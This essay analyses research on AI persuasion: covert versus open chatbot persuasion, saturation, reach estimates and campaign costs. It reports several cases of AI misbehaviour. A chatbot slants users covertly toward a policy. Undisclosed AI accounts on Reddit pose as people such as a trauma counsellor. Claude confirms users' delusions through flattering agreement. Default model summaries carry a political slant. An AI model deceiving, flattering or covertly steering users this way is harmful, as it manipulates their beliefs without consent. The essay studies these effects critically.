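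Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier tax example, the open conversation moved people by 9 points on a 100-point scale. That is close to the average Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 survey experiments, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

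The covert effect is small enough that it could be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each would have about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting views might reduce that to ±0.05. But even without that adjustment, the top of the range is about 0.12, only a third of the effect of the open conversation. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that covert persuasion was weak than of the exact size of its effect.

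The 21 points are more than we would expect if everyone had moved equally. If attitudes follow a bell curve and everyone shifts by 0.36 standard deviations, at most 14% of people cross any given threshold. Either many participants started close to the threshold between yes and no, or some moved much further than others. The second explanation would be consistent with participants differing in receptiveness, but we can't tell from the averages which is correct.

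### Too little exposure or weak arguments

The simplest explanation is that the policy rarely came up. If the covert chatbot was as persuasive as the open conversation each time it did, and nobody's views drifted back, one such occasion for every eleven participants would produce the whole effect of 0.034.

Views drift back, however. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on immigration, support for a policy rose by about 13 percentage points, but only about 5 points of that rise remained after five weeks. Retention was similar in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If 40% of the effect remains after each month, about 2.3% of participants would need to have a fully persuasive exchange each week to produce the covert result.

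With those numbers, influence would have nearly levelled off. The effect would close half the remaining gap to its limit of 0.04 standard deviations every three weeks, so after eight weeks it would have reached 84% of that limit. Almost everyone would still be open to persuasion, but the limit would be low because the topic came up so seldom. Doubling how often it came up would double the limit.

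The covert arguments may also have been weaker. A chatbot that has to hide its aim can't easily spend ten minutes arguing against someone's view when they asked about something else, and may be able to slip in only a sentence or two. In the expert-persuader experiments, an AI that made 12 factual claims per conversation had an effect of 9.7 points. Extending the curve down at 2.6 points per doubling of claims gives about 3 points for two claims, but this is a rough guess because the curve fits conversations with few claims poorly.

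The open conversation was about ten times as effective as covert persuasion, even though the experiments on disclosure found that people resist more when they know that a chatbot intends to persuade them. Being rare or brief weakened covert persuasion far more than avoiding suspicion may have strengthened it.

The conversation logs could help to separate these explanations. Some users of each chatbot will have raised the policy, and the two chatbots should behave identically until a user first raises it. Comparing the users in each group who raised it at least once would therefore show how much the covert arguments moved the people who received them. A large effect among these users would point to low exposure, and a small one to weak arguments. Comparing users of the covert chatbot who raised the policy with those who never did would be misleading, because people who raise it probably care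 more about it.

### Whether the audience was used up

The low total is very unlikely to mean that the covert chatbot had persuaded everyone it could. A single open conversation shifted another group by 21 percentage points, and because users were assigned at random, the covert chatbot's group probably contained a similar number of receptive people. The covert chatbot had shifted its group by only 1 point, so many of those people probably remained to be persuaded. Even if it had persuaded many people early on who then drifted back, they could be persuaded again.

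This doesn't rule out a narrower kind of saturation. Perhaps only a few people respond to a passing remark in an answer about something else, and the chatbot had persuaded them by the second week. Its influence would then have levelled off for that style of persuasion, even though a direct argument could still persuade many others. In mover–stayer terms, someone who is a stayer for passing remarks can still be a mover for direct arguments.

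Users of the covert chatbot might also have learned to resist it, if they noticed that it kept favoring the same side and began to discount what it said. The people who had the open conversation had no such reason for suspicion, because they had spent the previous weeks with an unmodified chatbot. A fourth group could test this by using the covert chatbot for eight weeks and then having the open conversation. If that conversation moved them less than it moved the people who had used the unmodified chatbot, the covert chatbot would have already persuaded some of the receptive users or taught people to resist. Because the covert chatbot persuaded so few people, resistance would more likely explain a large difference.

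A single total after eight weeks also does not show whether the effect had stopped growing. If it was still growing at a steady rate, covert persuasion would take about 85 weeks to match the effect of the open conversation.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar argument about attention and adds that people who volunteer for studies may not hold their beliefs very strongly. Weakly held beliefs could inflate the results of every survey experiment, but they can't explain the gap between Kalla's groups, which were randomly drawn from the same pool of participants.

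Specialists already expected political advertisements to have much less effect in real life than in surveys. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain if it ran on YouTube as an advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Kalla's covert chatbot had 9% of the open chatbot's effect when measured in standard deviations, and 5% on the yes-or-no question. The comparison is loose because an advertisement has the same content in both settings, whereas Kalla's two chatbots argued in different ways.

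The experiment compares covert persuasion that occurred only when the topic came up with open persuasion that the researchers arranged, so it doesn't measure how many people would accept an openly persuasive conversation if a chatbot offered one. Chen and colleagues gathered some evidence on this in 2025 by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering people $1 to talk with it. The advertising reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, fewer than one per hundred users reached. The conversations also suggested that survey participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through the advertising.

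Evidence from campaigns that send AI-written text messages supports Kalla's point about exposure. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign texted replied. If each reply had led to a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, the campaign would have shifted less than 0.4% of the voters it texted.

The result may not hold for other subjects. Kalla studied one economic policy, and participants already had a view on it that the chatbot could oppose. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, conversations had a much larger effect on views of an unfamiliar ballot measure than on views of well-known presidential candidates. People may also be more likely to ask a chatbot about a measure they have never heard of, which would increase their exposure. And a company could slant a chatbot on many subjects at once, and small shifts on each might add up to a noticeable change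 in someone's politics.

Longer use might also make chatbots more persuasive. Chen and colleagues expected this to happen as users came to trust the chatbots and grew attached to them. In the experiments with repeated conversations, users did grow more attached, but there was little sign that they grew more trusting. If the covert effect was already close to the level where decay balances new persuasion, a year of the same use would add almost nothing to it.

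The strongest reply concerns people who ask for advice, such as how to vote. They brought up the subject themselves and presumably want to use the answer. After the 2026 midterms, Princeton University researchers tested how ChatGPT responds to such requests. They recruited 167 users in five states with close Senate races and sent a fixed set of questions through each person's own account, as described in CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). When asked whom the user should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, compared with only 2 of 576 in a similar test before the election. Most of the candidates it named were Democrats.

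A chatbot that gives a recommendation in about one answer in twenty has far fewer chances to persuade than one that recommends something every time, but its developer could quickly change that rate. The study doesn't show how such advice affects beliefs, because the researchers recorded only ChatGPT's answers. They also chose the questions, so the results don't show how often voters ask for this kind of advice.

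Campaigns spend heavily on advertising, though its effect on vote choices is probably no larger than 1 point. If the covert effect is real, a similar shift from a widely used chatbot could matter in a close contest. Kalla's result is good evidence that survey experiments exaggerate the effect a slanted chatbot would have over two months of everyday use, but weaker evidence that the remaining effect is harmless.

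### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of nearly four million members. Users there state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a symbol called a delta.

The draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. For each suitable post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner, usually within about a quarter of an hour. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content. The researchers randomly assigned every post to one of three kinds of reply:

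| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Written from the post alone | 17% |
| Tailored to the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Written by a model trained on earlier successful replies | 9% |
| Human replies, for comparison | 3% |

The tailored replies succeeded more often than 99% of the community's regular commenters, but tailoring itself made almost no difference, much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' survey experiments. According to the draft, no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the replies.

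Random assignment supports the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply, but not the comparison with people. The researchers chose posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge, then dropped 583 of the 1,061 because the people who wrote them later deleted them. If people were more likely to delete a post after a frustrating discussion, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was.

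The researchers also didn't set aside any posts as a control group, so the experiment can't show how many additional people changed their minds because of the AI. If a post attracts 30 direct replies from people, each with a 3% chance of earning a delta, its author would award nearly one delta on average without any AI. A fast and well-written AI reply might have earned the delta that would otherwise have gone to the next person who made the same point.

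The experiment could not have measured saturation even if it had been flawless and published. Each post received a single AI reply rather than a planned series of arguments with the same person about the same opinion. A delta shows that someone reconsidered, at least in part, but not how much their view changed or whether the change lasted a week. New posts also brought new people and opinions, so the success rate could have stayed level for years even if a second argument to the same person never had any effect.

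The result does fit the view that exposure was the main obstacle in Kalla's experiment. On Reddit, where every poster had asked for counterarguments, undisclosed AI replies appeared to persuade about one person in six. Kalla's covert chatbot could make its case only when the subject came up, and it had very little effect. But the two experiments also differed in their topics, their participants and how they measured a change of mind, and people who post in a community for having their views challenged are probably more receptive than most.

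The researchers never published the study. In April 2025, the community's moderators told members about it, filed a complaint with the university and asked the researchers to withhold the paper. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the AI accounts had posed as people including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. The community's rules banned bots and required users to disclose AI-written comments. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. A university spokesperson then said that the researchers themselves had decided not to publish. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy of the draft that the site saved before public access ended.

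### The problem of consent

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the experiment. But according to the spokesperson, the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", recommended changes, and advised the researchers to comply fully with the platform's rules, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The committee's advice was not legally binding. iAfrica adds that the researchers falsely told the models that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

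The researchers defended the study as low-risk. They argued that malicious actors could already use the same methods on a far larger scale, so the public benefits from knowing how well those methods work. The moderators answered that users had come to discuss their views with other people. They added that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using the community's old posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it. The university's committee later said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before such studies.

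Asking for full consent is difficult because it would change what the experiment measures. People who know that a chatbot will argue against their view on tax would probably resist it more. Researchers can instead ask people to join a study of chatbots without revealing its exact purpose, and explain everything afterwards. That respects people more than the Reddit experiment did, but it leaves out anyone unwilling to accept vague terms, and those people may be the hardest to persuade. The Princeton researchers avoided the problem by studying ChatGPT's answers in the accounts of people who had agreed to take part, without trying to change anyone's mind.

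These constraints especially limit studies of saturation, which need repeated measurements. If researchers ask about the same tax policy every week, participants may guess the purpose, or start discussing the policy with the chatbot because the survey reminded them of it. Researchers could hide the question among many others and survey a different random part of each group at each date, but they would then need very large samples. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations at even one date takes about 13,600 people in each group, or about 4,900 if starting views predict later ones well.

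Ethical obligations also limit how long such a study can follow people. Once covert persuasion ends, researchers owe participants an explanation, and perhaps a correction of anything misleading the chatbot told them. A correction can reverse the change in belief, as it did in the conspiracy experiments, so researchers who debrief participants promptly cannot observe how the effect would have faded by itself. Waiting months to find out would leave participants misled in the meantime.

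## Records of deployed systems and estimates of reach

Kalla's field experiment followed about 3,000 people, while chatbot companies hold records of conversations with hundreds of millions. These records have no control group, so they can't show how many beliefs a chatbot has changed. They do show how many people it could influence and on what subjects, information that experiments with paid participants leave out.

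### How many people use chatbots, and for what

Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users between them in March 2025. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users later that year, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*

Most of these people are not discussing politics. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2025 that work accounted for 27% of ChatGPT use worldwide. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in four countries, found that personal use ranged from 55% of use in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil, and that its share was rising in all four. Health and wellness was a leading personal subject in all four countries. Current affairs were also prominent in Nigeria, religious questions in Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. A chatbot with a slant on public affairs would therefore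 have more opportunities to pass it on in Nigeria than in Brazil.

Estimates of political use vary widely. According to the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 8% of American adults had used AI for election information, while a survey for the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found 40%. The two surveys probably asked about different things, but any estimate of how many voters chatbots persuade still carries a fivefold uncertainty about how many voters use them for election information. A larger share of adults, 65%, at least sometimes see AI-written summaries in their search results, without having to open a chatbot.

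Ordinary conversations also tend to be much shorter than those in persuasion experiments. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports averages of 1.35 turns for translation and 1.39 for data analysis, though requests for advice and help with learning ran longer. Participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged seven. The Australian data also show how quickly habits change. Writing tasks often made up a third to a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024, but by 2025 people had moved towards conversational, reflective and personal topics. (The conversations come from WildChat, the collection that Qiu and colleagues used, whose users may not be typical.)

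### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team of two Anthropic researchers and two from outside the company, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for several kinds of harm. The most relevant here is reality distortion, in which a conversation leads someone to a false picture of the world. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest, so that no researcher had to read them.

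About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs, such as the user acting on a distorted belief, that the user had adopted it. Sharma and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, since people who come to believe something false rarely return to the chat to report it.

The figure measures something different from the effects in persuasion experiments, which are much larger. In the experiments, a chatbot argued for a chosen position in every conversation. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where users' views of the world were rarely at stake. Moderate or severe potential for any of the harms appeared in fewer than 1% of the software conversations, about 5% of those about society and culture, and about 8% of those about relationships and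 lifestyle.

Claude also seldom argued for a view of its own. The most common mechanism was flattering agreement with something the user already suspected, such as a plot by colleagues. Such agreement can strengthen a belief without converting anyone, and its influence doesn't seem to level off as persuasion in debates does. In most of the patterns Sharma and colleagues identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on and users built on each confirmation. But these patterns come from conversations already flagged for distortion, so those in which a user lost interest or Claude changed course early are probably missing.

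### Why a flat count is hard to interpret

Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.048%, about 48,000 of them would show a user adopting a distorted belief. If the same 48,000 people had one such conversation every day for a year, the total number of people affected would stay at 48,000. If each conversation involved a different person, the total would grow steadily to 17.5 million. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they can't distinguish between these cases.

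Counting people instead of conversations would solve this problem but leave several others. Suppose the tax chatbot persuades 8% of its users in their first month and nobody after that. If a million people join in January, 500,000 in February and 250,000 in March, it persuades 80,000, 40,000 and 20,000 of them respectively. The total number of people persuaded is levelling off because adoption is slowing, even though the March arrivals were as easy to persuade as the January ones.

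The total would also flatten if the company had released a more even-handed model in March. It could also flatten if reporting changed, for example because users stopped mentioning their opinions or the company adopted a stricter definition of a changed belief.

All of these can also make a count rise. Among conversations on which Claude users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. A change in the subjects people discuss could also raise the rate. If ten percentage points of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 points even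 if Claude and its users behaved as before within each subject.

Comparing new users with long-standing ones on the same date avoids many of these problems, because both groups use the same model and the company applies the same definitions to both. If influence levels off after three months, people who joined a year ago should be about as likely to hold the chatbot's view as people who joined three months ago, and more likely than people who joined last week.

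People choose when to join and whether to stay, so a difference in opinion between new and long-term users may not be due to persuasion. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new users already agree with the chatbot about tax, and it never persuades anyone. If 300 of the 600 who disagree find it irritating and leave within a year, 400 of the remaining 700 users, or 57%, agree with it. The rise from 40% to 57% looks like a persuasive effect of 17 percentage points.

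People who use a chatbot a lot also use it differently. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that, among participants who could talk about anything they liked, small talk made up a larger share of heavier users' conversations. A thousand messages from a heavy user may therefore include little more about tax than a hundred from a lighter user. Comparing users with themselves at earlier times, as Qiu and colleagues did in their lock-in test, removes fixed differences between people but brings back the problem of changes over time. A company could avoid both problems by giving randomly chosen applicants early access to a new chatbot and surveying both them and the applicants still waiting.

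### The missing trace

Tadepalli argues that we don't see the effects we would expect if AI persuasion were very powerful. Such effects might be visible without any company's records. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have gained support late in the campaign and done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

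He also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, meaning none had found a real audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The UK AI Security Institute likewise sees little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale.

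The election result is weak evidence about small effects. If the advertisements had moved half a point of support to the Republicans, then without them the polls would have underestimated Democrats by about four and a half points instead of four, and nobody could tell the difference. Persuasion that took place before the final polls would not have appeared as an error, because the polls would already have included it. Most of the money also went on advertisements that AI had helped to make, which people watch like any others, so their failure shows little about conversations with an AI system.

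Campaign chatbots provide a more direct test. Tadepalli reports that 1.7% of voters replied to one campaign's texts, and that between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That group is at most about one in 300 of the voters texted, too few for an opinion poll to detect the effect even if the chatbot had converted all of them.

Covert persuasion can also go unnoticed. The AI accounts on Reddit argued with people for months, and no visible change in opinion revealed them.

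Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. His best guess is that AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion. This is compatible with the experiments because Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships. Under that definition, someone who argues well but can't get people to listen is a poor persuader.

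Simon argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The campaign texts fit this account well, as do the influence operations, which failed before anyone had considered their arguments. On this view, the lack of a visible effect reflects low exposure rather than resistance.

The evidence counts against some stronger claims. If chatbots could already swing ordinary elections by ten points, the campaigns that paid for them would probably have noticed. The evidence has little bearing on a shift of one point. The same is true of a gradual shift among people who use a chatbot for other things, since that shift would not be concentrated in the last weeks of a campaign or benefit whoever spent the most.

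### How to estimate reach

When effects are too small to see in election results, researchers can estimate reach by multiplying its parts:

people contacted × share who engage × effect × retention

Here the effect is the percentage of engaged people who change sides because of the conversation, not their average shift in points.

Suppose a campaign texts 10 million voters about tax and 1.7% of them reply. Assume that every reply leads to a full conversation, and that it works as well as the one in Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, which raised support by 13 points, with 5 points left after five weeks. Then

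10,000,000 × 1.7% × 13% × (5 ÷ 13) = 8,500

The campaign has 170,000 conversations and persuades about 22,000 people. Five weeks later, 8,500 of them are still persuaded, or one for every 1,200 voters the campaign texted. The assumption that people who reply have full conversations is generous, since many will send one message and stop.

Because the parts are multiplied together, doubling any of them doubles the result. The parts that can realistically vary the most therefore matter most. The table shows the result of changing one part at a time, using low and high values from the studies described so far.

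| Part of the calculation | Low value | High value | People still persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 110,000 | 130 million | 94 to 110,500 |
| Share who engage | 0.9% | 40% | 4,500 to 200,000 |
| Effect | 1.5% | 21% | 980 to 13,700 |
| Retention | 14% | 42% | 3,100 to 9,300 |

The low estimate of people contacted is the number of American members of the survey platform Prolific, and the high estimate is half of all American adults. The 0.9% is the share of people who wrote at least two messages to a chatbot after seeing a paid advertisement for it, out of everyone who saw the advertisement. The 40% is the higher estimate of the share of adults who have used AI for election information. The low effect is half the gap in voting intentions between people who talked with pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots, and the high effect comes from Kalla's open conversation about economic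 policy. The retention figures cover different periods, from one month to about ten months.

The two parts of exposure vary by factors of about 1,200 and 45, while effect and retention vary by factors of 14 and 3. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general. A campaign should nearly always choose a way to reach ten times as many willing listeners over a somewhat better model.

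The ranges exaggerate the difference somewhat, because channels that reach more people usually engage a smaller share of them. Prolific has few members, but nearly all of them will talk to a chatbot for money. Advertising on Meta's platforms could reach 130 million adults, of whom about 1.1 million would have a conversation. That is 1,200 times as many people as Prolific could reach, but only ten times as many conversations.

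The formula also leaves out saturation. If the campaign texts the same 10 million voters again, doubling the estimate is correct only if different people reply. If the same 170,000 reply each time, later rounds mostly reach voters whom the chatbot has already persuaded or failed to persuade. The number of voters persuaded would then level off at well under 1% of those texted, even though about 98% of them had never heard the argument.

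### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues made the best-known estimate of this kind, measured in money. They paid for real conversations in three ways and compared them with video advertising, counting only the persuasion that would remain after about a month.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter | Most voters it could persuade |
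|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering nothing | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | Not estimated |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

Simon cites the chatbot range of $48 to $75, from the later published version, as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, less than 2% of the total in both Meta campaigns, and the rest went on advertising and payments to participants. Consistent with Simon's point about attention, free AI would have saved the campaigns almost nothing, whereas halving the cost of attracting people would have nearly halved the cost of each vote.

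The comparison with video depends almost entirely on one assumption. The videos and the chatbot were about equally persuasive in the survey experiments, but Chen and colleagues assumed that a video advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from their 12 experts. With the median answer, 14%, video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and the same month of advertising persuades about 294,000 people instead of 21,000. Video matches the cheapest chatbot's cost per persuaded voter if it keeps just over 2% of its survey effect.

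The chatbot figures are also optimistic. The $53 estimate counts all 102 people who wrote at least one message in response to the paid advertisement. Counting only the 73 who wrote at least two raises the estimate to about $73. If real users were half as persuadable as survey participants, every chatbot estimate would double, to between $96 and about $150.

These choices make sense for the question Chen and colleagues were asking, which was whether chatbots pose a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning. They gave the chatbot every advantage and still found that it cost only about half as much per voter and was harder to use on a large scale. Their conclusion that it did not yet pose a much greater threat is therefore fairly safe for the models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a newer model that persuaded twice as many people per conversation would halve the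 cost. Because the choices favored the chatbot, the same numbers are poor evidence that AI is actually cheaper.

The last column matters more for saturation than the price does. Once a campaign has talked to everyone on Prolific, it can't buy more first conversations there, at $2.39 or any other price. It has to recruit people who are harder to attract, so the cost of each additional voter rises even if the chatbot remains just as persuasive. A campaign would probably run out of people it could afford to reach long before it ran out of people it could persuade.

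### An assistant with a slight slant

People come to a general assistant with their own questions, so it doesn't have to buy their attention. It may also influence them without anyone intending it. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Each person read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, which wrote some in its default style and others with a deliberately liberal or conservative slant. All were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

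On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Deliberately liberal summaries moved readers 0.28 standard deviations toward liberal views, and deliberately conservative ones moved them 0.13 toward conservative views. The default summaries therefore had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had told the AI to persuade.

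The default effect is uncertain. If the four groups were equal in size, its margin of error is about ±0.13, so the effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. It was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison also covers only two events and one model, and it depends on Wikipedia, which is not perfectly neutral. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o framed many similar events in a liberal way, but they did not test whether those summaries changed anyone's opinion. They also did not ask participants for their opinions again later.

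Even so, the result shows how a weak effect can add up to a large reach. Suppose that all AI assistants share this slant on some contested question, and that every American who uses AI for election information asks about it once. There are about 260 million adults, so that means between 21 million people (8%) and 104 million (40%). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations carries at most 5.6% of people across any given threshold. Assume that 40% of the change remains after a month, as in the conversation experiments. Then the assistants would have changed the side of at most

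21 million × 5.6% × 40% ≈ 470,000 people

on the lower estimate of use, and about 2.3 million on the higher one. A campaign that texted all 260 million adults, with the same assumptions as before, would have persuaded about 220,000. Its conversations have more than twice the lasting effect on each person who engages, but far fewer people engage.

The assistants' figure is an upper bound on a rough guess. Kalla's eight-week result is a reason to expect less, because the shift was about one percentage point and could be zero. Rival assistants could also lean in opposite directions. When the Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 people ask ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, the answers leaned slightly towards each user's side, by 0.10 standard deviations. A slant like that would push Democrats and Republicans apart without moving the average, so the calculated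 net reach would be zero.

The two kinds of influence would also level off differently. The campaign's total would stop growing once its texts no longer attracted new people, which could take only a few rounds. The assistant's users return whenever they have a question. If they asked something related every month, and each slanted answer worked as well as the first, the average effect per user would settle at about 0.23 standard deviations within about four months. The number of people affected would keep growing as long as new users arrived, and a company could change the direction of the slant for all of them with its next model.
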